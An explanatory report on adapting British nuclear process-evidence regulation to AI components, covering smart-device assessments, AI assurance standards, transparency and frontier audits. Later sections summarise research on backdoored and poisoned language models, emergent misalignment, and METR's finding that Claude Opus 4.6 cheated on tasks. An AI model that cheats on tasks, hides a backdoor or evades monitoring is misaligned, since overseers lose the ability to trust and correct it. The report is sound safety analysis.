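A supplier with missing records may still have done good work. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification* (Guerra and Sheridan, 2014) compares two instruments with similar documents missing. One maker followed the good practice of 20 years ago but has since lost the files, while the other never had a disciplined process. An assessor with a general understanding of how each company worked can tell the two cases apart, and can support the first instrument with tests, code analysis and field experience. The same evidence may not be enough for the second, because without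 configuration management nobody can be sure that the tests apply to the version the plant will install. The paper concludes that even a case built mainly on the product needs two pieces of process evidence: an understanding of the process the maker followed, and confidence in its configuration management.

### A pressure transmitter goes through the process

The Rosemount 3051 measures pressure and sends the reading as an electrical signal. Its maker, Emerson, has sold about 8 million since 1988. Saopraseuth and colleagues, who include Emerson staff and the assessors from Adelard, describe how it was assessed under Emphasis.

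The two companies first agreed on access to confidential material. Emerson spent a few weeks answering the questions and supplied more than 150 archived documents. The assessors visited for seven days and also looked at a related temperature transmitter. They talked to the people who had developed the devices, and asked for proof that engineers had followed the written procedures and that the procedures had worked. Emerson had carried out more than 230 peer reviews in the software architecture phase alone. After the visit, the assessors went back to the documents and judged every answer.

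The 3051 became the first smart device in Britain to complete the assessment at safety integrity level 3, which assessors usually take to support a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000. It reached only level 2 in a configuration where a single hardware fault could defeat the safety function. British licensees were still verifying the result when the paper came out. Emerson, whose transmitters already had certificates from many agencies, described the assessment as one of the most rigorous it had been through. The paper does not identify the gaps the assessors found in the 3051, and it may not be a good source on them because the device's maker co-wrote it.

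All of this concerned production excellence. ONR's examples of independent checks on a class 1 smart device include static and dynamic analysis of the source code, statistical testing, tests of the device itself and data on prior use. In *Safety Demonstration of a Class 1 Smart Device*, Guerra, Butler and George tried some of these checks on a Moore Industries temperature transmitter. They were working for Hitachi-GE, which had to show ONR a workable way of justifying smart devices in a proposed reactor.

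They first set aside functions the plant would not use for safety, such as digital communication, and analysed the code to check that these could not interfere with the temperature measurement. This let them reserve the most demanding method, formal proof, for the measurement code. They wrote a mathematical specification for one fairly complex function and proved that the code met it. They also searched the whole program for typical defects, and fed the device simulated sensor signals to test its accuracy, its response time and its behaviour when a wire broke. They chose different tools from the maker's throughout. This was a feasibility study, so they took each check only far enough to show it could be done.

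Access to the code matters because some faults are very hard to find by testing. *Assessment and Qualification of Smart Sensors* (Guerra, Bishop and colleagues, 2010) gives an example. The main program reads the device's error status to add a trivial warning. Before it can write the new value back, another routine interrupts it and records a safety fault. The main program then resumes and overwrites the status from its old copy, erasing the record of the safety fault. This happens only if the interruption falls within a tiny interval, so thousands of tests might never trigger it. An analyst can find it by listing the data that both routines use.

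### When the maker refuses to share the code

Guerra, Bishop and colleagues obtained source code from most of the makers they approached. The first agreements took many months, but later requests were easier. The makers worried mainly about the cost of repeated assessments for such a small market, and they generally liked the idea of a package of extra evidence that the customer would pay for.

If a maker still refuses, ONR's response depends on the class of the system.

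| Class | ONR's starting expectation | If the maker refuses the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Analyse the code if it is feasible to obtain it | A broader set of other checks, such as more tests on the running device |
| 2 | Static and dynamic analysis of the code | Statistical testing may be appropriate, once all reasonable attempts to get the code have failed |
| 1 | Code analysis and statistical testing | ONR suggests no alternative |

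The task force recommends something similar but ties it to the probability of failure on demand that the device must achieve. If that probability is higher than about 1 in 100, the licensee may not need the code. At about 1 in 100, the task force expects code analysis. If the maker refuses to provide the code, the licensee should show that it tried to get it and that no non-computerised or already justified device is available, and then carry out statistical testing. As a last resort, the licensee can combine different instruments that each meet a lower standard, and audit their makers to check that the instruments really are different. At 1 in 1,000, the task force wants the full analysis of code and circuits.

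At these levels, statistical testing can replace code analysis with little effort, since a claim of 1 in 100 needs fewer than 500 tests without a failure. But code analysis is only part of the independent checks, and ONR's example scheme still calls for production evidence at every class, including class 3. British practice can therefore handle a maker that keeps its code secret but opens its records, or one that has lost its records but hands over its code. It offers much less when a maker withholds both, as an AI developer may do.

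### Pre-existing software and IEC 61508

In 2026 the task force updated its separate chapter on pre-existing software, which covers components a supplier might reuse in a nuclear system, such as operating system services and mathematical libraries. The chapter exists because nobody can impose nuclear requirements on development that has already finished. For safety systems, the licensee must still analyse and review the finished component as thoroughly as new software. If the specification is missing, somebody has to reconstruct it by reverse engineering. The task force warns that making the case for pre-existing software will often be harder than for new software, and that records of past use are often too poor to make up for missing knowledge of the product and its development.

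The licensee must also verify that nothing, including an erroneous input or misuse, can activate the component's unneeded functions in a way that harms the functions the plant needs.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 offers three routes for existing software. Route 1S is for software developed in compliance with the standard. Route 2S, "proven in use", relies on documented service history and applies only where the function is clearly restricted. Route 3S is for software whose development did not comply, but it still requires evidence that somebody has systematically tested and reviewed all parts of the design and code. It also requires adequate design documents and a precise statement of what the software must do in its new application. The assessor must consider credible ways for the software to fail and any functions that the application does not need.

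### Commercial-grade dedication and certificates

American operators use a procedure called commercial-grade dedication to put ordinary commercial products into safety roles. Federal regulations define it as an acceptance process that gives reasonable assurance that the item will perform its safety function. The regulations treat the item as equivalent in that respect to one made under a nuclear quality assurance programme.

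The buyer, or a specialist company acting for it, identifies the item's critical characteristics and verifies them by one or more of four methods: testing and inspecting the item, surveying the supplier's quality controls, watching the supplier make or test the item, and examining the performance record of the item and its supplier. This works well for a valve, whose critical characteristics are mostly dimensions and materials that the buyer can measure. In 1996, EPRI, the US utilities' research institute, added "dependability" characteristics for digital equipment, including the quality of the development process. The buyer cannot establish these by inspection and testing alone, so it usually has to look at how the supplier worked.

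Since 2022 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has endorsed industry guidance that lets a buyer rely on an IEC 61508 certificate from an accredited certifier instead of surveying the supplier's development process.

British regulators are more cautious about certificates. Even for low-integrity components, Parkes expects the licensee to examine the underlying evidence and check that the certifier's methods were equivalent to established ones. The task force wants both licensee and regulator to have access to the detailed certification report, and any difference between the certified and installed versions to be justified. It also sees a practical advantage in certification, because a supplier may open its files once for a certifier but not for each customer. In either country, a certificate is useful because a competent outsider has seen the process. Certification changes who needs access,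 so it would help with AI only if developers gave certifiers access that they refuse to customers.

### How far can independent evidence make up the difference?

ONR has not said how much additional independent evidence would make up for a given weakness in the supplier's evidence, and the British industry is still working on the question. Bishop (*Nuclear regulations in transition*, 2025) says that Adelard is leading a CINIF project on the balance between the two kinds of evidence, but reports no findings.

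Another current CINIF project concerns simple devices with limited functions. Adelard's *Peter Bishop presents a paper at ESREL 2022* (2022) gives the reasoning behind it, which is that all smart devices face the same assessment criteria, however simple or complex they are. The paper it announces proposes adjusting the rigour of the assessment to the device's simplicity. This could spare makers of pressure sensors considerable work, but it would not help an AI developer, because a large neural network is not a simple device.

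There is also a precedent for technology that no standard fits. One British plant wanted to use a programmable logic chip to detect vibration in its fuel assemblies, a function in the lowest safety category. The only international nuclear standard for such chips covered the highest category. Guerra and Sheridan's *Justification of an FPGA-based System Performing a Category C Function* therefore drew on several standards and guidelines, and weighted each requirement partly by how directly it helped to show that the chip would behave as needed. Because the technology was new to British plants, the justification received more scrutiny than is normal for a function of that importance. Anyone proposing the first AI component in a similar role should expect the same extra scrutiny.

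### Which conditions hold for AI?

These precedents worked because the devices had limited functions and stable versions, and because assessors could usually get the supplier to cooperate and read the code themselves.

**Limited function.** The user of a smart device can adjust a few settings but cannot add functions. A narrow machine-learning model is similar in that it has one job and a limited set of outputs, though its inputs are far more varied than a transmitter's. A pretrained general model has abilities that nobody has fully listed. An assessor cannot set aside the unneeded ones the way Guerra, Butler and George set aside the transmitter's digital communication, because the same weights produce the wanted and unwanted behaviour. Fine-tuning the model for one task does not remove the problem, since other abilities may remain.

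**Stable versions.** Emerson labels every transmitter with its hardware and software versions, and the version that Adelard assessed had been on sale since 2012. An operator can get the same stability from a narrow model by freezing its weights and treating any retraining as a new product. The same works for a general model if the operator has its own copy of the weights. An operator that uses the model through the developer's servers depends on the developer to keep the version unchanged and to report any change. Stability therefore depends mostly on the contract and on where the model is installed. The harder problem is that AI developers replace their models so quickly that an assessment lasting many months might end with approval for a model that its maker no longer supports.

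A small company that sells inspection software has good reason to help a nuclear customer, and its training set may be small enough to review. A developer of general models has less to gain from helping. Emerson's case is mildly encouraging because the company cooperated even though nuclear plants can account for only a small part of a market of 8 million transmitters. But Emerson could answer the assessors' questions with specifications, reviews and test records, whereas an AI developer might have no such specification to show, even if it were willing to cooperate.

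Neither kind of AI meets the condition of readable code. Guerra, Bishop and colleagues found that smart devices typically contained tens of thousands of lines of code, of which as little as 20% might be critical. They called this a "sweet spot" for analysis because the programs were simple enough for many techniques but still did useful work. Even conventional devices can exceed this size, such as a sensor the task force mentions with 16,000 lines of code for its main function and another 100,000 for its communications. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, so working backwards from the code, the usual remedy for missing design documents, is largely unavailable.

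A narrow model thus meets the conditions on function and version, can often meet the condition on cooperation, and fails the condition on code. If its makers open their records, it resembles a smart device whose source code is unavailable, and ONR has a workable approach to such devices at classes 2 and 3. A general model may meet only the condition on version.

### Components that nobody can justify

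The closest precedent for a general model is probably an ordinary office computer. British operators wanted to use PCs running Microsoft Windows for some minor safety functions, but they could not assess how Microsoft had developed it. Guerra and Sheridan (2014) describe an approach that the nuclear industry developed for this purpose. It relies on a hazard analysis rather than on showing that the PC is reliable. The analysis identifies how the PC might fail, including by responding too slowly, and how each failure would affect the surrounding system. If existing protections are not enough, the designers change the surrounding system or, where that is impossible, add procedures for the staff.

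Operators typically use this approach when they claim no better than one failure in 10 demands. ONR considers such alternatives for low-integrity systems case by case and expects them to follow the principles of ESS.27. An operator could try the same approach with a language model without knowing anything about its pretraining, but the hazard analysis would be harder. When a PC freezes, the operator can usually see it or fit a timer that detects it. A language model can fail by quickly giving a fluent but wrong answer, and the surrounding system would need some way to recognise the error.

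## What can an AI developer's records show, and would full disclosure be enough?

Emerson, the maker of the pressure transmitter, satisfied its assessors by giving them access to its archive. An AI developer could also hand over many records, including data sets, training code, logs of training runs and evaluation results. But these records don't justify as much confidence as the ones ONR asks for, and the difference is much larger for a general model than for a narrow one.

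### Production excellence, element by element

The chain of production evidence ends at the specification. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, explains why AI components rarely have a complete specification. Engineers usually turn to machine learning because nobody can write down the right answer for every input. Instead, they state the task in general terms, such as finding people in a picture, and collect examples of inputs with the right outputs. They then train the model to fit those examples, which serve as the real specification.

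A model's training examples can teach it a different task from the stated one without anybody noticing. Adelard imagines a model that is meant to find anomalies in medical radiographs but learns to recognise the name of one hospital printed on them, because most of the positive examples came from there. The model's developer could still have impeccable records, with a correct label on every image.

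A reviewer of a narrow model can compare its training images with the task. A reviewer can't do this with a large language model's pretraining data, because nobody chose the text as examples of what the model should do for its users. Some developers write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Testers can judge answers against such a document, which helps with independent assessment. But the document states aims, and an engineer can't trace a sentence in it through a design to the part of the model that carries it out.

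| Element of production excellence | Narrow machine learning | Pretrained general model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | A stated task and performance target, with labelled examples filling in the rest | At best a description of desired behaviour, which the pretraining data do not express |
| Accepted standards | Methods exist for cars and aircraft, but nuclear practice has not settled | No standard links a way of pretraining to a level of reliability |
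| Quality management | Ordinary systems work if they also cover the data | The same systems could work, but outsiders seldom see the records |
| Verification of each phase | Reviewers can check labels, coverage, and the separation of training and test data | Developers can check data filters and measure progress, but have no detailed requirement to check the result against |
| Traceability | From hazard to requirement to data set, but not from data to weights | From stated aims to evaluations, but not to pretraining data or weights |
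| Change control | Ordinary version control, with full retesting after retraining | The same if the operator holds the weights; otherwise the developer decides |

The verification row probably matters most. In conventional development, each phase gives engineers a chance to find faults introduced in an earlier one. Adelard thinks this is unlikely to be possible for an AI component, because nobody can tell by inspecting the weights whether training achieved what the designers intended. So even a developer that followed a good standard exactly might prevent fewer faults than a conventional supplier.

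Adelard sees no need for a new method of tracking versions, provided that the developer tracks the data, the training procedure and the final model as well as the code. Working out what a change affects is harder. A programmer who corrects a routine can often retest only the parts that depend on it, but retraining a model can alter its answers to any input. Even presenting the same data in a different order can produce a significantly different model. Adelard therefore expects almost any change to require complete revalidation.

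This also undermines ONR's rule that when checkers find many faults, the dutyholder should go back through the process for similar errors. An engineer who finds a wrong answer from a neural network often can't identify the step that caused it, and so has no obvious place to look for others like it.

### Standards for systems that learn

Other industries have tried to adapt process evidence to machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021) set out a six-stage method called AMLAS in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. Each stage produces part of a safety case. The stages could be applied to a model for detecting cracks in weld radiographs as follows.

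1. The engineers define the model's safety role, including what happens in the wider system if it misses a crack.
2. They turn that role into requirements for the model. It might have to find nine in ten cracks above a certain length, and still do so when the film is unusually dark.
3. They derive requirements for the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and justify any shortfall.
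4. They train the model and record why they chose its type and settings.
5. They verify the model on data that the development team did not use or see.
6. They integrate the model into the system and check that the assumptions behind the earlier stages hold there.

This restores much of the chain that ONR wants. An assessor can ask why the data contain so few thick welds and trace the answer back to a requirement and a hazard. The assessor still can't trace how the data led to the weights, so AMLAS has to rely on tests for that step.

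The European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls its version "learning assurance". Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with design going down one side and testing up the other. The agency's diagram is a W because it adds data management, training and a first verification of the trained model in the middle. Engineers then convert the model into the form that will run on the aircraft and verify it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.

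For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) builds on the industry's existing safety standards. It treats a data set as having its own life cycle, from requirements to maintenance, and calls for a safety analysis of the data as well as the model. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can issue faster than a full international standard.

All of these methods specify what a developer should do and record, but none gives an assessor grounds for saying that the resulting model will fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands. Conventional standards have the same weakness, though long experience partly makes up for it. Adelard warns that any definition of good practice for AI may quickly go out of date.

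The methods also need a defined task. A reviewer can say whether 5,000 radiographs are relevant and balanced for finding cracks, but would struggle to say what "balanced" means for a large part of the public internet. A supplier that fine-tunes a general model could follow AMLAS for its own data, but not for the pretraining. Adelard accepts that a pretrained model may still be reasonable in lower-hazard applications, where building a new model would be out of proportion to the risk. But it wants the operator to know enough about the training data to show that they are relevant, and most developers don't provide that much detail.

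### The 2026 sandbox

ONR has tried some of this on real proposals in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies work through a new technology together before anyone asks for permission to use it. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the sandbox, which ran for seven months until March 2026, after a pilot in 2023. The Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the defence nuclear regulator took part, along with four dutyholders. They drafted parts of a mock assurance case with three claims: that the requirements are well enough defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will still meet them later.

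One of the two use cases, on nuclear waste, covered two separate systems. Every model was narrow, learned from labelled images or video, and would stop learning before it entered service.

Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C want AI to make the first inspection of weld radiographs. One model would sort the films into cleared and defective, and another would decide which defects need action. A radiographer would review the films with actionable defects but only periodically check the cleared ones. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% chance of detecting an actionable defect, at 95% confidence. Twenty-nine detections in a row would support a claim to meet that target, by the formula for failure-free tests. The target is roughly as demanding as a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10.

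The developers train and test these models only on images of defects. Such a test can reveal missed defects but not false alarms on sound welds. ONR says the requirements should weigh these two errors against each other, because false alarms lead to rework and missed defects are dangerous.

**Waste sludge.** A model would estimate how runny sludge is from video of falling drops, by measuring how they deform. It would then recommend to an operator how full to make each storage skip. The provisional target is to get at least two in three drops right. The developers had not yet produced the training data, but would probably film materials of known consistency on a test rig. Sellafield's published figure for the possible saving is £100 million to £500 million.

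In waste sorting, a model would pick out particular items by sight, as operators do now. The manual process, which includes gamma checks, currently sends nothing to the wrong category, and the aim is to match that while working faster. The model detects about 80% of items. A gamma detector that uses no AI would check those, but it isn't clear that this would catch items the model misses.

The weld inspectors had a data problem because high-quality manufacturing leaves few defects to learn from. ONR advises dutyholders to consider early on whether data from other applications or synthetic images would be appropriate. Adelard is wary of relying on simulation alone, because every simulation leaves something out and nobody can predict how small differences in the data will affect the trained model.

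ONR also found that suppliers may raise intellectual property objections when a dutyholder asks them for evidence. The dutyholder remains legally accountable regardless of its contract, so ONR wants it to address such objections early. The sandbox hardly tested this problem, because the operators are developing the weld and sludge systems in-house and, as ONR acknowledges, the short timetable limited suppliers' chance to join.

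Narrow models were easier to validate than other kinds of AI, since a person can look at a radiograph and see whether the defect is there. ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. This finding is not a formal regulatory position, and an independent team would assess any real application. It is still the best available evidence that a British dutyholder could build a production case for a narrow model. The sandbox left out general models, so it provides no comparable evidence about them.

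### What developers keep secret

An operator that wants to use a general model first has to deal with the developer's secrecy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company could publish about its leading model. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because only 9 of the indicators stayed the same and some became stricter.

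| Developer | How it acquired the data | Properties of the data | How the model should behave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 75% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 67% |

Developers are much more willing to publish their aims than what went into their models. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed none of their data's "properties", which are basic facts such as its size, the languages and subjects in it, and whether outsiders can get access. None of the 13 disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its evaluation questions, so an outsider can't tell whether a good score reflects ability or memorized answers.

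The index measures what companies publish, not what they would show an assessor under a non-disclosure agreement. Instrument makers would probably do badly on a similar index, yet British assessors get to see their files. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits and competition discourage others from doing so, but they attribute most of the variation to the companies' own choices.

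The EU's AI Act now requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the required contents as a "common minimal baseline". The provider identifies itself and the model, describes the data sources, and states the types of data and their overall size, which it can give in very broad bands. For data collected from the web, a large company lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken.

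According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these summaries are meant to provide transparency and help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. They were not designed for safety engineers. An assessor could learn from a summary that a model's training data included a certain website, but not which pages the developer kept or how often the model was trained on them.

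The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Its powers go well beyond the public summary. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the office can demand technical documents, evaluate models, require access to them and impose fines. ONR has no such powers over an AI developer, and a British operator can't use the AI Office's.

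California has required a "high-level summary" of training data since January 2026. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, finds the early summaries vague. OpenAI's, for instance, lists publicly available internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, which would be true of many models. Orr also argues that even a complete list would not be enough, because it shows what a developer included but not why. Developers build data sets by trial and error, then document them as if they had followed a tidy plan. Nuclear regulators would also object to such records, since the international task force asks for evidence about the process "actually executed".

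### If a developer disclosed everything

If a developer handed over all of its data, code and records, with the reasons for every choice, an assessor would know far more, but several recent experiments suggest that they still could not work out how the model would behave.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions about unrelated topics. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. On a wider set of questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

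In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the users' requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour disappeared. A reviewer who checked only the code would have found the same flaws in both data sets and could not have told which one would cause the misbehaviour. In another version of the training data, the insecure code appeared only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model misbehaved when the phrase was present and otherwise seemed normal, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

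This is the stage of development that a nuclear supplier could document best. A set of 6,000 examples is small enough to read in full. A careful reader would certainly have found the flawed code and might have rejected the data because of it. But few readers would have predicted how training on it would affect answers to unrelated questions, and a safety case would need that prediction.

Sometimes even a careful reading of the training data does not reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

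They repeated the experiment with a model that had become broadly misaligned through training on insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open questions, while the control models did so less than 1% of the time.

The transfer mostly failed when the two models did not start from the same base model. The numbers look harmless, but a record that they came from a misaligned model with the same base would be a clear warning to an assessor. Cloud and colleagues' result therefore weakens the case for inspecting data but strengthens the case for recording where the data came from, which is a fairly traditional kind of process evidence.

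Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) examined deliberate sabotage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. They found that 250 of these documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, while 100 did not work reliably. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, so that larger training sets would require more poisoned documents.

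For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. That text's 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) would fill about 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. A reviewer who picked documents at random would have to read about 720,000 of them for an even chance of seeing a poisoned one. Reading that many would take 500 days at one a minute without a break.

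A computer could have searched the data much faster, and gibberish is easy to detect. An attacker with a subtler aim would write less conspicuous documents, but the experiment doesn't show that 250 of those would be enough. Souly and colleagues also didn't test pretraining on models as large as today's leading ones, or show that the effect survives all the later stages of training. The safest conclusion is that a small proportion of unchecked data is not necessarily a small risk. Sampling works well for finding common faults in a data set, but it is a poor way to rule out this kind of attack.

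### Are new abilities really sudden?

Large models also seem to acquire some abilities abruptly as developers make them bigger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. One example is arithmetic. The smaller versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, scored close to zero on problems such as adding three-digit numbers, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion weights.

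If such jumps are real, even perfect records of how a developer built its last model would be a poor guide to the next one. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that researchers had mostly created the jumps by their choice of measure. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the marker gives credit only if all ten are right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p^10.

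| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column improves steadily, but anyone who saw only the right-hand column would see almost nothing and then a jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps largely disappeared and improvement looked smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures: one requires an exact match, and the other scores multiple-choice questions all or nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced artificial "emergence" in image models by choosing similarly harsh measures.

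Their argument probably explains many of the original examples, but maybe not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their average error in predicting text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until that error fell below a threshold, and then improved. This happened even with continuous measures of performance.

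The dispute matters less for a safety case than it seems to. An operator who follows a ten-step instruction from a model usually needs all ten steps to be right, so the harsh measure is often the relevant one. Smooth underlying progress would help if the developer measured it and could convert it into a failure rate for that task, which requires more than a general record of training. The results of Betley and colleagues don't depend on which side is right, because their model changed its behaviour without changing size.

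### What control of the data can achieve

Process control still has some use for general models. In at least some cases, developers who deliberately change the data can change the model roughly as they intended.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted models that lack knowledge useful for making biological weapons. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and some on data from which automatic filters had removed text on dangerous biology. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining.

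Filtering of this kind would do well on the three tests for a substitute because it targets a specific weakness, differs from tests of the finished product, and has been shown to work. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it in the question.

Knowledge of a specialised subject is also a favourable case, since a model can't easily recall facts it never saw. General tendencies are harder to trace to particular documents, but the data affect them too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about AI systems to the pretraining data of similar models. When the extra documents described AI behaving well, the rate of misaligned choices in their tests fell from 45% to 9%. Further training to make the models helpful assistants weakened the effect but did not remove it. The improvement is large, but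 a 9% rate is still far from the reliability that ONR would credit to a safety system.

Researchers can run such experiments only if they control the whole process or someone has published it. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released 16 models of up to 12 billion weights, with the training data, the order in which the models saw it, and 154 saved copies of each model from different points in training. This let them restart training from a late point, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones in the remaining data. The retrained models showed less gender bias on the targeted test. An assessor could use the same method to test whether a developer's claimed control has any effect, which no written procedure can establish.

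Complete openness is still rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases described as open, and none provided all the information about data that the accepted definition of open-source AI requires. Most let users download the weights and little else. Mozilla does mention a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of its national model.

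An operator who chose a fully open model would avoid the secrecy and the dependence on a developer's goodwill. Its assessors could search the training data for poisoned documents, check whether test questions had leaked into it, and record which other models had generated any of the text. The operator might have to accept a less capable model, however, and would still lack a specification. No filter could remove the documents that will one day cause the model to misread a valve diagram, because nobody knows which ones they are.

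## Can audits and verifiable records rebuild the missing evidence?

Most leading developers are unlikely to publish everything about how they made a model, but they might show more to someone who promises to keep it secret. Emerson opened its archive to Adelard's assessors on that basis. An AI developer could do the same for an outside auditor, and cryptography could make some of its records hard to fake. With either approach, production evidence remains a separate part of the case, and the operator tries to fill the gaps in it.

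### What an auditor would see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose regular outside audits of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. Auditors would use confidential information to check a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against accepted standards. The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusion. A high-level audit might therefore establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

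| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees, on top of the level below | What the audit could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers and written reasoning, some internal documents, and the company's statements about training | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed training runs, any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months | Samples of training logs, part of the training data, records of computing use, safety cases, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
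| 3 | Several years | All weights and training data, and any system or decision the auditor asks about | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered only level 1 immediately achievable. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest, if serious investment began soon.

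Only audits at level 2 or above provide the kind of production evidence ONR wants. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations, compares its written policies with what staff did, and bases its conclusions mostly on direct evidence. At level 1, the auditor relies largely on the company's account of training and spends much of the time testing the model. A nuclear assessor would class that testing as an independent check on the finished product. An operator who presented a level 1 audit as production evidence, and then ran similar tests as the independent check, would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

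Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. This rule would help when a closed development process leaves an assessor with no specific weakness to target. Under the proposal, findings would also lapse when the facts behind them change, which could happen within days for a frequently updated model.

### One completed review

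METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Anthropic defined sabotage as "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". METR's review is one of the most fully documented outside reviews so far.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the full report with METR on 11 February, including five passages it withheld from the public. Anthropic also shared a draft of its internal critique and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR reviewed the new version. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible.

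METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's argument about training. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals partly because it was trained similarly to the previous version, Opus 4.5. After seeing private information about what had changed, METR concluded that the differences were too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one. It wanted experiments showing that changes of this size had not affected such behaviour before.

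The private exchanges also revealed smaller facts, such as that Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for any that might reward seeking power, and the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff did a basic check that these tasks looked no worse than the rest, which removed much of METR's concern. Documents that Anthropic had already published showed another weakness. As evidence that the model's abilities were limited, the company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher. Five of them had first said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

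METR worked from documents, correspondence and its own measurements of the model, so there was much it could not check, and it had to trust Anthropic's account of matters such as the scan. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it used its editorial control only to have one minor point reworded. The review was probably closer to level 1 than level 2 on the scale used by Brundage and colleagues.

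METR's agreement also depended partly on evidence about the finished product. It would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. But METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it searched for cheating differently each time. Together with other misbehaviour, this made METR doubt that the training gave the model no incentive to misbehave. ONR similarly counts it against the development process when independent checkers find many faults.

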